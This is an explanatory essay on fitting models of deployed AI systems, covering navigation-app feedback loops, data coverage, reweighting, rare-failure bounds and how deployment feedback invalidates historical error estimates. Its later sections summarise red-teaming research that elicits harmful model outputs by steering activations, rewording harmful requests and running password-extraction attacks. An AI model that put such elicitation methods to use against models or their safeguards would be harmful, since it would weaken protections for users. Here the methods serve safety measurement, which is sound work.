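# Fitting models of deployed AI systems from data, and what happens when deployment adds a feedback loop

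## What is being modelled, and why the model comes from measurements

An engineer builds an empirical model by fitting its form or parameters to measurements instead of deriving them from known laws. Most models of deployed AI systems are empirical because they have to describe both the software and how people, markets or machines respond to its outputs. Those responses matter as much as the outputs.

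A navigation service such as Google Maps is a familiar example. When a driver enters a destination, the service predicts a travel time for each of several routes. It then ranks the routes by predicted time and shows them in the app, according to DeepMind (2020), which developed the predictor with Google. The driver chooses a route, which adds one car to it. One car makes no difference, but people drive over a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps, according to a company figure in The Hindu's *Google explains how it predicts traffic, plans routes on Maps*. At that scale, the predictions help produce the traffic they are meant to forecast.

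The *process* in this example is the whole circuit of predicted times, the drivers who read them and the traffic that results. Its inputs come from outside the circuit, such as the number of people who want to travel, the weather and road closures. Its outputs are measurable results, such as speeds and travel times. The predictor has its own input (recent speeds) and output (a predicted time). An *operating point* is the set of conditions around which the process runs at a given time. A wet Monday at half past eight with a third of drivers following the app is one operating point, and a Sunday night with the same third is another. The *adoption share*, written $m$, is the fraction of drivers the predictions influence. Like the weather, it is part of the operating point.

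If the service computes its predictions but shows them to nobody, it runs in *open loop*, meaning that the traffic affects the predictions but the predictions don't affect the traffic. Once drivers see the predictions, the speeds that result from their choices become the next inputs, and the service runs in *closed loop*. The path from prediction to driver to road to the next prediction is a *feedback loop*. The term covers any arrangement in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives or the data people use to judge it.

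*Measuring Traffic* (2008) describes a predictor of travel times on a freeway network, shortly before deployment closed its feedback loop. Its developers were still building the website that would give commuters in Los Angeles a predicted time and the fastest route. Until then, regular drivers chose their routes from experience. The developers hoped the guidance would make the network more efficient, so they wanted the release to change the traffic that the predictor had to forecast.

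### The predictor and the model of the whole process

Two models are easy to confuse in a case like this, and one of them, the travel-time predictor, is part of the product. In *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021) describe the predictor that Google deployed. They group the roads into stretches of about 20 connected segments, each 50 to 100 metres long on average, and train a neural network to predict how long a car will take over a stretch, starting now or at fixed moments up to an hour ahead. The inputs are speeds and travel times over roughly the last half hour, averages for the same time of day and week over the past 17 weeks, and the length and road class of each segment. The training targets are actual trip times. None of the inputs they list represents how drivers will respond to the prediction.

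An engineer, a regulator or a researcher may also model the whole process, with the predictor as one component. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) did this for Florence, Milan and Rome in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*. They estimated the demand for trips from GPS records, took recommended routes from services that included Google Maps and TomTom, and simulated the traffic in SUMO, an open-source simulator. They raised the share of drivers who follow the recommendations from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. In heavy traffic, full adoption cut the number of distinct road segments in use by between 4 and 14 per cent, depending on the city and the service. Carbon dioxide emissions fell at low adoption, but past a certain share they levelled off, and sometimes they rose above the level without any recommendations. With Bing Maps routes in Rome, emissions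 were lowest at 20 per cent adoption and rose at higher shares to as much as 9.1 per cent above the no-recommendation level.

A model of this sort can be used to answer questions that the predictor cannot, but it too depends on recordings, and on assumptions where recordings are lacking. For example, simulated drivers without the app take the simulator's fastest route with a small random deviation, which is an informed guess about how people choose. Because the researchers requested routes for future dates, so that the services would fall back on typical traffic, the recommendations do not react to the jams they cause. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports another simulation of Milan, also built on SUMO, in which emissions at low adoption were higher than with no adoption and fell only when about half the drivers followed the app. Cornacchia and colleagues, by contrast,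 find reductions at low adoption. The two simulations drew their routes from partly different sources, which may explain the disagreement. Determining which is right about the real Milan would require measurements at those adoption shares.

*agent-risk* (2026), which concerns changes to AI agents already in use, formalises this point. The evaluator declares a family of candidate models and keeps every one that reproduces the observed logs. Each remaining model implies some risk for the changed agent. If they all imply the same risk, the logs identify it. If the implied risks differ, the evaluator can report only a range. In general, a quantity is *identifiable* when unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely.

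Unlike the predictor, the model of the whole process may have to run without new measurements. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, distinguish prediction, in which a model uses the latest measured outputs to compute the next one, from simulation, in which it uses only the inputs and its own earlier results. They warn that a model can predict well and fail completely as a simulation. The predictor in Google Maps gets fresh speeds every few minutes, but an evaluator modelling a release that has not happened yet has no measurements of it to correct the model as it runs.

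### First-principles, grey-box and black-box models

System identification, the engineering discipline of building models from measured inputs and outputs, sorts models by how much prior knowledge goes into them.

A *first-principles* model contains only known laws and known constants. Traffic theory has one for an idealised single-lane road made up of cells, on which a car moves forward one cell at a time and only if the next cell is empty. Let the road be a closed ring of $L$ cells, with cars in a fraction $\rho$ of them. Once the traffic has settled, the cell ahead is free a fraction $1-\rho$ of the time, and a full circuit takes

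$$T = \frac{L}{1-\rho}.$$

A formula gives the time a car takes to go round a ring road from the share of cells that hold cars, so nobody has to measure it. On a ring of 100 cells, the trip takes 125 time units when a fifth of the cells hold cars and 200 when half do. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) uses this formula to give simulated drivers predicted travel times on a network where they choose their routes. The formula is only approximate there, because the roads are not rings and the traffic may not have settled.

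A *grey-box* model takes its form from theory and its parameters from data. Schoukens and Ljung give the example of heating water with an immersion heater. Heating depends on power, which is proportional to the square of the voltage, so fitting a linear model from voltage to temperature will fail. The engineer instead uses the squared voltage as the linear model's input and estimates the coefficients from measurements.

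*A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) defines a *black-box* model as one built from measured data alone. The Google Maps network is close to this. Its designers supplied some prior knowledge, the map of which road segments connect, but no law of traffic flow and no account of how drivers behave. The rest is in weights fitted to recorded trips. The tests that Derrow-Pinion and colleagues report used 661 million examples for Los Angeles alone.

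A first-principles model of the whole navigation process would need a law for how drivers respond to a predicted time. Nobody has such a law, so theorists have to assume one. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) proves that traffic on two routes settles to a steady state for a broad family of driver responses. It then assumes the logit model, a standard formula for choice in which a faster route attracts more of the drivers but not all of them, and shows that the app can raise the average travel time. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) also specifies how app users react, but in its model traffic need not settle, and drivers can keep switching between highways while congestion swings back and forth. The two models may differ in more than their assumptions about drivers, but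 each conclusion holds only for people who behave as the model assumes, and no proof can establish how drivers in a particular city behave.

The software's behaviour is not much easier to derive. A neural network's code fixes its architecture, but its behaviour depends on the weights learned in training. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues name variability during training as the main obstacle to release, because versions saved at different points would have given users different experiences despite sharing the same code. The owner can measure the finished network's behaviour by running it on any input, but outsiders have less information. The team that simulated the three Italian cities could not see the services' algorithms and could only send them queries.

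Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* that classical control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and plants, mostly deals with systems of fixed dimension. A motor, for example, always has the same few state variables. An AI service acts on a large population whose size can vary unpredictably and whose makeup changes as commuters, taxis and delivery vans come and go, so a law that was correct for last year's users might not fit this year's.

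### The argument of Zhou and co-authors

Zhou and colleagues describe an AI system and its users as a closed loop. At step $k$ the system issues an output $\pi(k)$. Each of $N$ users has a private state $x_i$ and takes an action $y_i(k)$ at random, with probabilities that depend on the output and on that state. The total,

$$y(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i(k),$$

perhaps after some filtering, returns with a delay as data for retraining. In the navigation case $\pi(k)$ would be the displayed times, $x_i$ would include where driver $i$ is going and how much she dislikes side streets, $y_i(k)$ would be 1 if she takes the motorway and 0 if not, and $y(k)$ would be the number of cars on the motorway. Their own worked case is consumer credit, where a lender refits its scorecard to repayments that earlier decisions helped to shape.

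Zhou and colleagues draw a three-step argument from this picture. First, models in AI are empirical, meaning that they come from measurements of existing processes. Second, controlled studies cannot supply such data across a variety of operating points. An engineer can run a motor at ten speeds under ten loads, but someone studying a city's drivers or a bank's borrowers must take the data from the process as it happens to run. Third, when people use the model to try to improve the process, for instance by sending information to its users, they create a feedback loop that was not there before. The data do not reflect the loop's influence, so the change may invalidate the model. Zhou and colleagues add that proposed solutions frequently ignore the loop.

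The first step is hard to dispute. The second is too strong, because some platforms can and do experiment. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, a study of forecasts that move the markets they forecast, lists several sources of the missing variation, including A/B exposure (different users get different versions at random) and staggered deployment. A navigation company could withhold its predictions from randomly chosen drivers for a month. The second step still matters in a weaker form. An operator will create only operating points whose consequences it can accept, and few would send a whole city down the same road as an experiment. Regulators and outside researchers usually cannot run the experiment at all. Drivers also share the roads, so those without the app feel the effects of those with it, and Cornacchia and colleagues therefore expect a comparison of the two groups to understate the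 effect.

The third step fits a first release, such as the Los Angeles website, better than it fits an update. By Google's own account, Google Maps had provided traffic data for 13 years when the company announced the new predictor. The January 2020 trips used as training data in the published tests therefore already included drivers who were reacting to older predictions. The loop was in the data, though it ran through a different predictor and its effect was mixed with everything else that affects traffic. Zhou and colleagues also note that data sets often come from processes already in closed loop. They are right to write "may", because a service with a few hundred users in a large city closes a loop too weak to spoil anybody's model.

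### What a fitted model promises

Fitting usually means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the model's outputs $\hat{y}$ agree best with $N$ measured outputs $y$:

$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl(y(t)-\hat{y}(t\mid\theta)\bigr)^2 .$$

The sum covers only the recorded moments. If it is small, and stays small on recordings that the engineer kept out of the fit, the model should be accurate on new cases that arise under the same conditions. The fit gives no assurance about other conditions. Schoukens and Ljung show measurements from the wing of a fighter aircraft, which a shaker vibrated at low and medium strength. The resonance frequency and damping changed with the strength because of friction and gaps in the bolted joint between the wing and the missile. A model fitted to the low-strength test would therefore have been wrong about the medium-strength one. Schoukens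 and Ljung strongly advise against extrapolating unless the engineer knows from physical insight what shape the relation has outside the data, and engineers lack such insight into user behaviour.

The promise can fail because conditions change to ones the data doesn't cover. When lockdowns began in 2020, worldwide traffic fell by up to half, according to Engadget's *Google Maps is improving travel ETAs with DeepMind AI*. Historical patterns had been a reliable guide until then. Two weeks after an abrupt change, 15 of the weeks in a 17-week average still come from the old conditions. 9to5Google reported that Google responded by having its models prioritise the last two to four weeks of traffic over older data. This could work because the new conditions were by then producing data. An engineer who compares incoming inputs with the recorded ones has a fair chance of noticing such a change.

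The promise can also fail because the data lack a relationship that deployment introduces. Consider an invented town where 1,000 drivers go to work each morning by road A or road B. Road A takes $20 + n_A/50$ minutes when $n_A$ cars use it, and road B takes $25 + n_B/50$. Out of habit, 500 drivers take each road, so the recorded times are 30 and 35 minutes, and a predictor fitted to the records predicts these times. The town then releases the predictions in an app. If 100 drivers move from B to A, the times become 32 and 33 minutes. If 200 move, they become 34 and 31, and the app, which still predicts 30 and 35, is recommending the slower road. When the app issues its prediction each morning, the weather, the day of the week and the number of people about to leave home all look as they did in the records, so checking the inputs would not reveal the problem. Ten more years of records without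 the app would still give 30 and 35 minutes. Schmitt proves for a simple linear case that no amount of such *passive data*, recorded while a model's outputs had no effect on the process, can reveal how large the effect will be.

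## Checking whether the data cover the conditions the system will meet

*Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the operating points the deployed system will meet. An engineer can check much of it before release because she can list and count these conditions. She lists the operating points that deployment will produce, compares them with the recorded ones, and estimates how much data she has on each. Where she has little, she runs an experiment, restricts the system to conditions the data cover, or states a bound on how often it could fail. The check assumes that no new feedback loop changes how the process responds to a given input.

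### Listing the operating points

The list should also include how often each condition occurs. Software engineers use the term *operational profile* for a probability distribution over the demands and conditions that a program meets in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that such a profile should be defined for specific users, because two groups can use the same model and see different failure rates. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. The weighted average is 83.8 per cent if four fifths of a user's questions resemble the easier set, and 62.3 per cent if only one fifth do.

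Deciding how finely to divide the conditions is hard. Zhao also cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Testers of such a model have to sample formats in the proportions that users produce them. But separating every condition soon becomes useless, because twenty yes-or-no conditions make over a million combinations, and a million records would contain fewer than one per combination on average. The engineer therefore has to group conditions, assuming that the system behaves similarly within each group.

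The frequencies usually come from the logs of an earlier version or from a small trial. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally lack such evidence because real conversations are private and laboratories usually cannot share them. A laboratory that has logs can replay past conversations through a new model, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), but the logs cover only past users.

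### Inside and outside the recorded range

Suppose that the true response to an input $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$, and that an engineer who doesn't know this has records for $x$ from 1 to 4. She draws a straight line through the two ends:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{x+2}{3}.$$

Inside the range, the line's largest error is 0.083, at $x=2.25$, where the line gives 1.417 and the true value is 1.5. At $x=25$ the line gives 9 and the true value is 5. Testing the line on records she had set aside would not have revealed this larger error, because those records also lie between 1 and 4.

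A closer fit within the range of the data can make predictions outside it worse. The parabola through the true values at $x=1$, 2.25 and 4 is off by at most about 0.012 within that range, but at $x=25$ it gives $-10.2$. An engineer who knew from physics that the response was proportional to $\sqrt{x}$ could have predicted the correct value, 5, from a single record.

The range of the data is easy to see when there is only one input, but with several, each input can lie within its recorded range even though the combination is missing from the data. For example, a traffic data set may contain rain on quiet roads and heavy traffic in dry weather, but no heavy traffic in rain.

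Inputs also have to vary enough within the range to reveal the response. System identification calls this requirement *persistent excitation*. Consider a process whose output depends on its last two inputs:

$$y(t) = b_1u(t-1) + b_2u(t-2).$$

If the input stays at 1, every output equals $b_1+b_2$. When that sum is 1, the pair $(0.9,\,0.1)$ fits the records as well as $(0.1,\,0.9)$, and a longer recording wouldn't help distinguish them. Their predictions differ as soon as the input changes. A jump from 1 to 2 raises the next output by 0.9 under the first pair and by 0.1 under the second.

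For the general condition, write the inputs that the model uses at time $t$ as a vector $\varphi(t)$, here $(u(t-1),\,u(t-2))$, and average over the $N$ recorded moments:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\varphi(t)\varphi(t)^{\top}.$$

The records determine the coefficients only if $R$ is invertible, and its smallest eigenvalue must stay above some fixed positive number as the recording grows. For the constant input, all four entries of $R$ are 1 and the determinant is 0. If the input instead switches at random between 0 and 2, the determinant approaches 3, and the engineer can estimate both coefficients. The engineer still cannot detect curvature, because this input has only two levels. For example, the straight line and the square root fit records taken only at $x=1$ and $x=4$ equally well.

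Zhou and colleagues stress the absence of controlled experiments, and without them data from live services often lack this variation. A shop that raises its prices every Friday and at no other time cannot separate the effect of price from the effect of Friday. Similarly, a controller that sets the input by a fixed rule can hide the system's response to that input, which matters for data recorded under feedback.

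### How much old records are worth under new inputs

When the old and new inputs overlap, the engineer can reweight the old records. She gives a record with input $x$ the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

so a condition that will be three times as common in deployment counts three times. If the response at each $x$ has not changed, the weighted average estimates the average under the new inputs. The price is precision, because a few records may carry most of the weight. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would give roughly the same precision:

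$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]}.$$

Suppose the inputs shift from a normal distribution with mean 0 to one with mean $\mu$, both with variance 1. The weight is then $e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2}$, and the expected value of its square is $e^{\mu^2}$. Dividing the number of records by this expected value gives the approximate effective sample size. For 10,000 records, that is about 3,679 if the mean shifts to 1, 183 if it shifts to 2, and one if it shifts to 3.

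The collapse occurs because few old records lie where the new inputs are common. With a new mean of 3, half of the new inputs exceed 3, but only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 old ones do. The largest old input is typically about 3.85, and a fifth of the new inputs lie beyond it. An effective sample size computed from the observed weights can therefore be too high, because the records that would have received the largest weights are missing from the data.

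Reweighting cannot help where the old data have no support, meaning that $p_{\text{old}}(x)=0$ at inputs the new users will produce, because there are no examples to weight. An engineer with no recordings of children's speech cannot learn how a speech recogniser handles children by reweighting recordings of adults. She needs new recordings or a law that connects the two cases.

Zhao also warns that 2,000 responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, because responses share users, conversations and retrieved documents. Suppose the responses come from 200 conversations of ten responses each, and outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The standard formula for clustered samples then gives an effective sample size of $2{,}000/(1+9\times0.5)$, or about 364 independent trials.

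### Learning from logged decisions

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, from a log of decisions made under an earlier policy. It cannot try anything itself. Coverage here concerns pairs of a situation $s$ and an action $a$, and theorists often measure it by the largest ratio between how often the new policy would reach a pair and how often the log contains it:

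$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{log}}(s,a)}.$$

If $C=20$, no pair is more than twenty times rarer in the log than under the new policy. If the new policy would take an action that the log never contains in that situation, $C$ is infinite. Coverage is harder to get for long sequences of decisions. Suppose the old policy chose between two replies by tossing a coin at each of ten turns, and the new policy always makes one particular choice at each turn. On average, only one in 1,024 logged conversations will match the new policy from start to finish, or about ten in 10,000.

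Thin data are especially dangerous when a program searches them for the best action. If 100 rarely used replies each satisfy the customer half the time, and each appears four times in the log, the probability that at least one has a perfect record is 99.8 per cent. A program that picks the highest recorded success rate will then choose a reply that works half the time over one that succeeded in 7,000 of 10,000 cases.

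A *pessimistic* program ranks actions by the lower end of a confidence interval. At 95 per cent confidence, four successes in four trials support a success rate of at least 0.47, and 7,000 in 10,000 support at least 0.69, so the program chooses the well-tested reply. In the standard theory, a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as a good policy if the log covers that policy, whereas the usual guarantees without pessimism require the log to cover every policy the learner might select. However, the program never collects the data that would show whether a rarely used reply is better.

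Testers can be similarly cautious when the operational profile is uncertain. When nobody can defend exact frequencies, Zhao suggests keeping a set of plausible profiles and, for variation in wording, reporting a lower bound across them. In the reading-comprehension example, a tester who knows only that the easier questions make up 60 to 80 per cent of use would report 76.6 per cent, the lowest score for any share in that range.

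### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures matter even if they are so rare that a large test contains none. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. The company would need about three million tests without a failure to lower that bound to one failure a day. The calculation assumes that the tests match real use and that the person judging the answers catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles.

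*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about harmful outputs with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, which take too much computation to estimate by plain sampling. Deliberately provoking failures, then correcting the estimate for having done so, can reduce the number of tests needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this method to the range of answers a model can give to a fixed request. They put 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always taking the most probable next word, but 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

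To avoid sampling so many answers, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is the same weight used above for shifted inputs, except that the tester now chooses the sampling distribution. The support condition still applies, so the altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original can. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial systems usually don't have.

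Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what will happen on queries that nobody has tested. For each test query they compute an *elicitation probability* $p$, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In most of their experiments they calculate the probability of one specified harmful sentence from the model's own word probabilities. A query can therefore be informative even if the model never fails on it. They convert $p$ into a score,

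$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

and let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top end, $\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line. The score that one query in $n$ will exceed is then

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

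On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in a thousand has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

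Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72 per cent of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a release look safer than it is.

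The tests covered deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set, since checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. The test and deployment queries also came from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates two assumptions in the method. The tail must stay straight out to the size of the deployment, and the test set must contain the kinds of input that will cause the highest scores. If one prompt in 300 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of 44 prompts will usually contain none, so the fitted line will describe only the ordinary prompts, but a deployment of 891 will usually contain at least one dangerous prompt.

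Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that the WildChat data set marks as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, whereas Jones and colleagues had found that forecasts tended to be too high. One likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about each substance with one instruction to one model, while WildChat prompts come from many people and vary more. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that noise in the standard fit usually pushes the forecast up, and that a kind of input missing from the data pushes it down.

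The forecast was even less accurate when the test prompts did not match deployment. In a game where users try to extract a password from a model, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts from only the mildest family of attacks, and the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They propose fine-tuning the model so that its tail follows the line more closely. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two constructed settings, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. But the fine-tuning requires scores on sets of inputs as large as the simulated deployment, so somebody still has to collect the dangerous kinds of input.

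### Do larger training sets solve the problem?

Broader data do help. Records up to $x=25$ would have shown that the straight line was wrong, and large models have trained on such varied material that many inputs resemble something they have seen, which makes many errors rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that all the models tested fail on well under 1 per cent of school mathematics problems generated from templates. But their failure rates still differ. On one template, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614 per cent of the time.

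Rare behaviour is much more sensitive to the inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19. A typical rewording would change the probability less, and the models they tested were fairly small.

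In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) test ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimate how often a prompt causes an extremely long answer and, for the open models, extreme repetition. They estimate these rare events' probabilities in stages. If a tenth of prompts pass a first level of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and three tenths of those reach the target, the probability is $0.1\times0.1\times0.3=0.003$. They found severe behaviour in every model, and its probability varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. Their prompts are artificial sequences of word fragments, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

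None of these experiments compares two models that differ only in the diversity of their training data, so they can't show how much diversity helps. Schwarzer and Niekum found no trend in forecast error across models from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, but model size isn't the same as data diversity. The experiments do show that models with very large training sets can still behave quite differently when the inputs shift, though newer models may be less sensitive.

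The reply is also mistaken because what the model has learned is different from what the engineer knows about the model. A training set with millions of Spanish sentences may contain no measurement of how the finished product handles a billing dispute in Spanish. Zhao points out that more observations reduce sampling error but don't correct a profile that misrepresents the users.

### Deciding what to do about the gaps

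Zhao gives an illustrative release rule for a customer-support assistant. The company accepts it for billing disputes only if the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5 per cent. Suppose that an invented company runs 10,000 independent test conversations without a serious failure. Taken together, they give a bound of 0.03 per cent, far below the limit. The company then divides them by operating point:

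| Operating point | Expected share of use | Tests, all without failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, text only | 84% | 9,000 | 0.03% |
| Spanish, text only | 12% | 940 | 0.32% |
| English with a scanned bill | 3% | 60 | 4.9% |
| Spanish with a scanned bill | 1% | 0 | none |

The two text-only groups meet the limit. For scanned bills in English, the company needs 119 tests without a failure, so 59 more would be enough if they all pass. If one fails, the total needed rises to 188. The company should run this small experiment. It has no evidence about scanned bills in Spanish, so it can either run 119 tests or send those customers to human staff.

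Restricting the range works only if the system can recognise when it has left the range. Software can easily detect a scanned bill, but it may not recognise a new kind of manipulative prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation to experiments because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test.

If the company can neither test nor exclude the last group, it has to assume that every such conversation could fail. Weighting each of the four bounds by its group's share of use, with a bound of 100 per cent for the last group, gives an overall bound of about 1.2 per cent. This is forty times the bound from the pooled tests, and most of it comes from the 1 per cent of use that nobody has tested. The pooled bound was valid only for the mix of conversations in the test, where scanned bills made up 0.6 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

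The result also applies only to the version and the users the company tested. If the company changes the model, the instructions or the documents the assistant retrieves, some of the old tests may no longer apply. If it starts selling in Portugal, the table will need a new row, which will have no tests yet.

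## How a new feedback loop makes a sound model wrong

A coverage check would not have revealed the error in the invented town, where an app sent drivers to the slower road. The missing quantity was the drivers' response to the predictions.

### Why passive data cannot reveal the effect

Schmitt derives the general result from a model with a single step. Let $H$ be the history the forecaster knows, $A$ the action that somebody takes on the forecast, and $Y$ the next outcome:

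$$Y=\mu(H)+\beta A+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu(H)$ is the expected outcome if nobody acts, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero whatever $H$ and $A$ are. The *feedback coefficient* $\beta$ is how much the outcome changes when the action increases by one unit. If $Y$ is the speed on a road and $A$ is the number of cars an app sends there, $\beta$ is negative.

In passive data $A$ is always 0, so the term $\beta A$ disappears and the records follow $Y=\mu(H)+\varepsilon$ for every value of $\beta$. Collecting more records therefore improves the estimate of $\mu$ but doesn't help estimate $\beta$. This is an extreme case of an input that varies too little for its effect to be estimated. It is easy to miss because few engineers list the future effect of their own predictor among its inputs.

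The missing coefficient matters because the model's error after release depends on it. *Historical risk*, $R_0$, is a model's expected error on passive data. *Deployment risk*, $R_m$, is its expected error once people act on its outputs, at adoption share $m$. The difference $R_m-R_0$ is the *feedback gap*. For a forecast $f$, squared error and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, multiplying out the square gives

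$$R_m(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f-\mu)^2\right]+\sigma^2}_{\text{historical risk}}\;\underbrace{-\,2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[A(f-\mu)\right]+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[A^2\right]}_{\text{feedback gap}}.$$

The gap changes with $\beta$ unless the action is always zero. Two worlds can therefore produce identical records but different deployment risks for the same forecast, so the records do not determine the deployment risk.

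Suppose $\mu(H)=H$, $H$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. The forecast is $H$, and people act on it in full, so $A=H$ too. No forecast can do better on passive data, because the only error is the noise. The forecast's deployment risk is $\beta^2+0.25$, which is 0.25 if $\beta=0$, 0.50 if $\beta=0.5$, and 2.07 if $\beta=-1.35$, more than eight times the error the engineer measured.

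The gap can also be negative. A forecast of $2H$ is twice as large as it should be on the historical records, where its risk is 1.25. If people act on it in full and $\beta=0.5$, the outcome becomes $2H+\varepsilon$, so the forecast becomes accurate and its risk falls to 0.25.

The theorem does not give the size of the feedback in any real case. An engineer who knows $\beta$ from another source can put it into the formula. For rainfall, $\beta$ is zero because carrying an umbrella does not change tomorrow's rain. If $\beta$ is unknown, the engineer needs data in which the action varies, such as data from a randomised release.

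### How the ranking of two models can reverse

If feedback added the same amount to every model's error, engineers could still use historical risk to choose between models. It doesn't, because different forecasts lead to different actions. Take forecasts of the form $cH$, where a $c$ below 1 makes the forecast more cautious, and let the action be $mcH$. The outcome is then $H+\beta mcH+\varepsilon$, and the deployment risk is

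$$R_m=\bigl(c(1-\beta m)-1\bigr)^2+0.25.$$

With $\beta=-1.35$, the bold forecast $c=1$ and the cautious forecast $c=0.25$ compare as follows:

| Adoption share $m$ | Risk of bold forecast, $c=1$ | Risk of cautious forecast, $c=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (passive data) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

At full adoption, the actions taken on the bold forecast change the expected outcome from $H$ to $-0.35H$, so when it predicts a rise, a fall is more likely. The cautious forecast becomes more accurate with adoption, because the smaller actions taken on it reduce the expected outcome from $H$ to about $0.66H$, closer to the $0.25H$ it predicted. An engineer would have picked the bold forecast whether they chose on passive data or compared error rates in a trial on 10 per cent of the traffic.

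Each forecast helps produce the outcomes used to score it, so the two deployment risks come from different sets of outcomes. As a result, no single recorded sequence can be used to calculate both.

Schmitt's paper is theoretical, and he presents these numbers as an illustration, not as evidence about any real market. Even in the theory, the order of these two forecasts reverses only when $-\beta m$ exceeds 0.6, so with $\beta=-0.5$ the bold forecast stays ahead at every adoption share. The crossing point also depends on the assumption that the effect grows in proportion to adoption. Schmitt notes that measured price impact tends to grow with the square root of the amount traded. If $\sqrt{m}$ replaced $m$ in the formula, the order would flip at an adoption share of about 0.20.

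He does point to market events that resemble the reversal. Published patterns in share prices tend to lose predictive power once they are widely known, and in August 2007 many funds' trading strategies, which were based on similar signals, failed at the same time. These events fit the mechanism, but they don't measure $\beta$. A published pattern can also fade because it was partly a statistical accident.

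### What the loop can change

Schmitt's theorems assume that the inputs $H$ come from the passive distribution and that only the outcome responds. In practice, a feedback loop can also change which inputs arrive and make each case depend on earlier ones.

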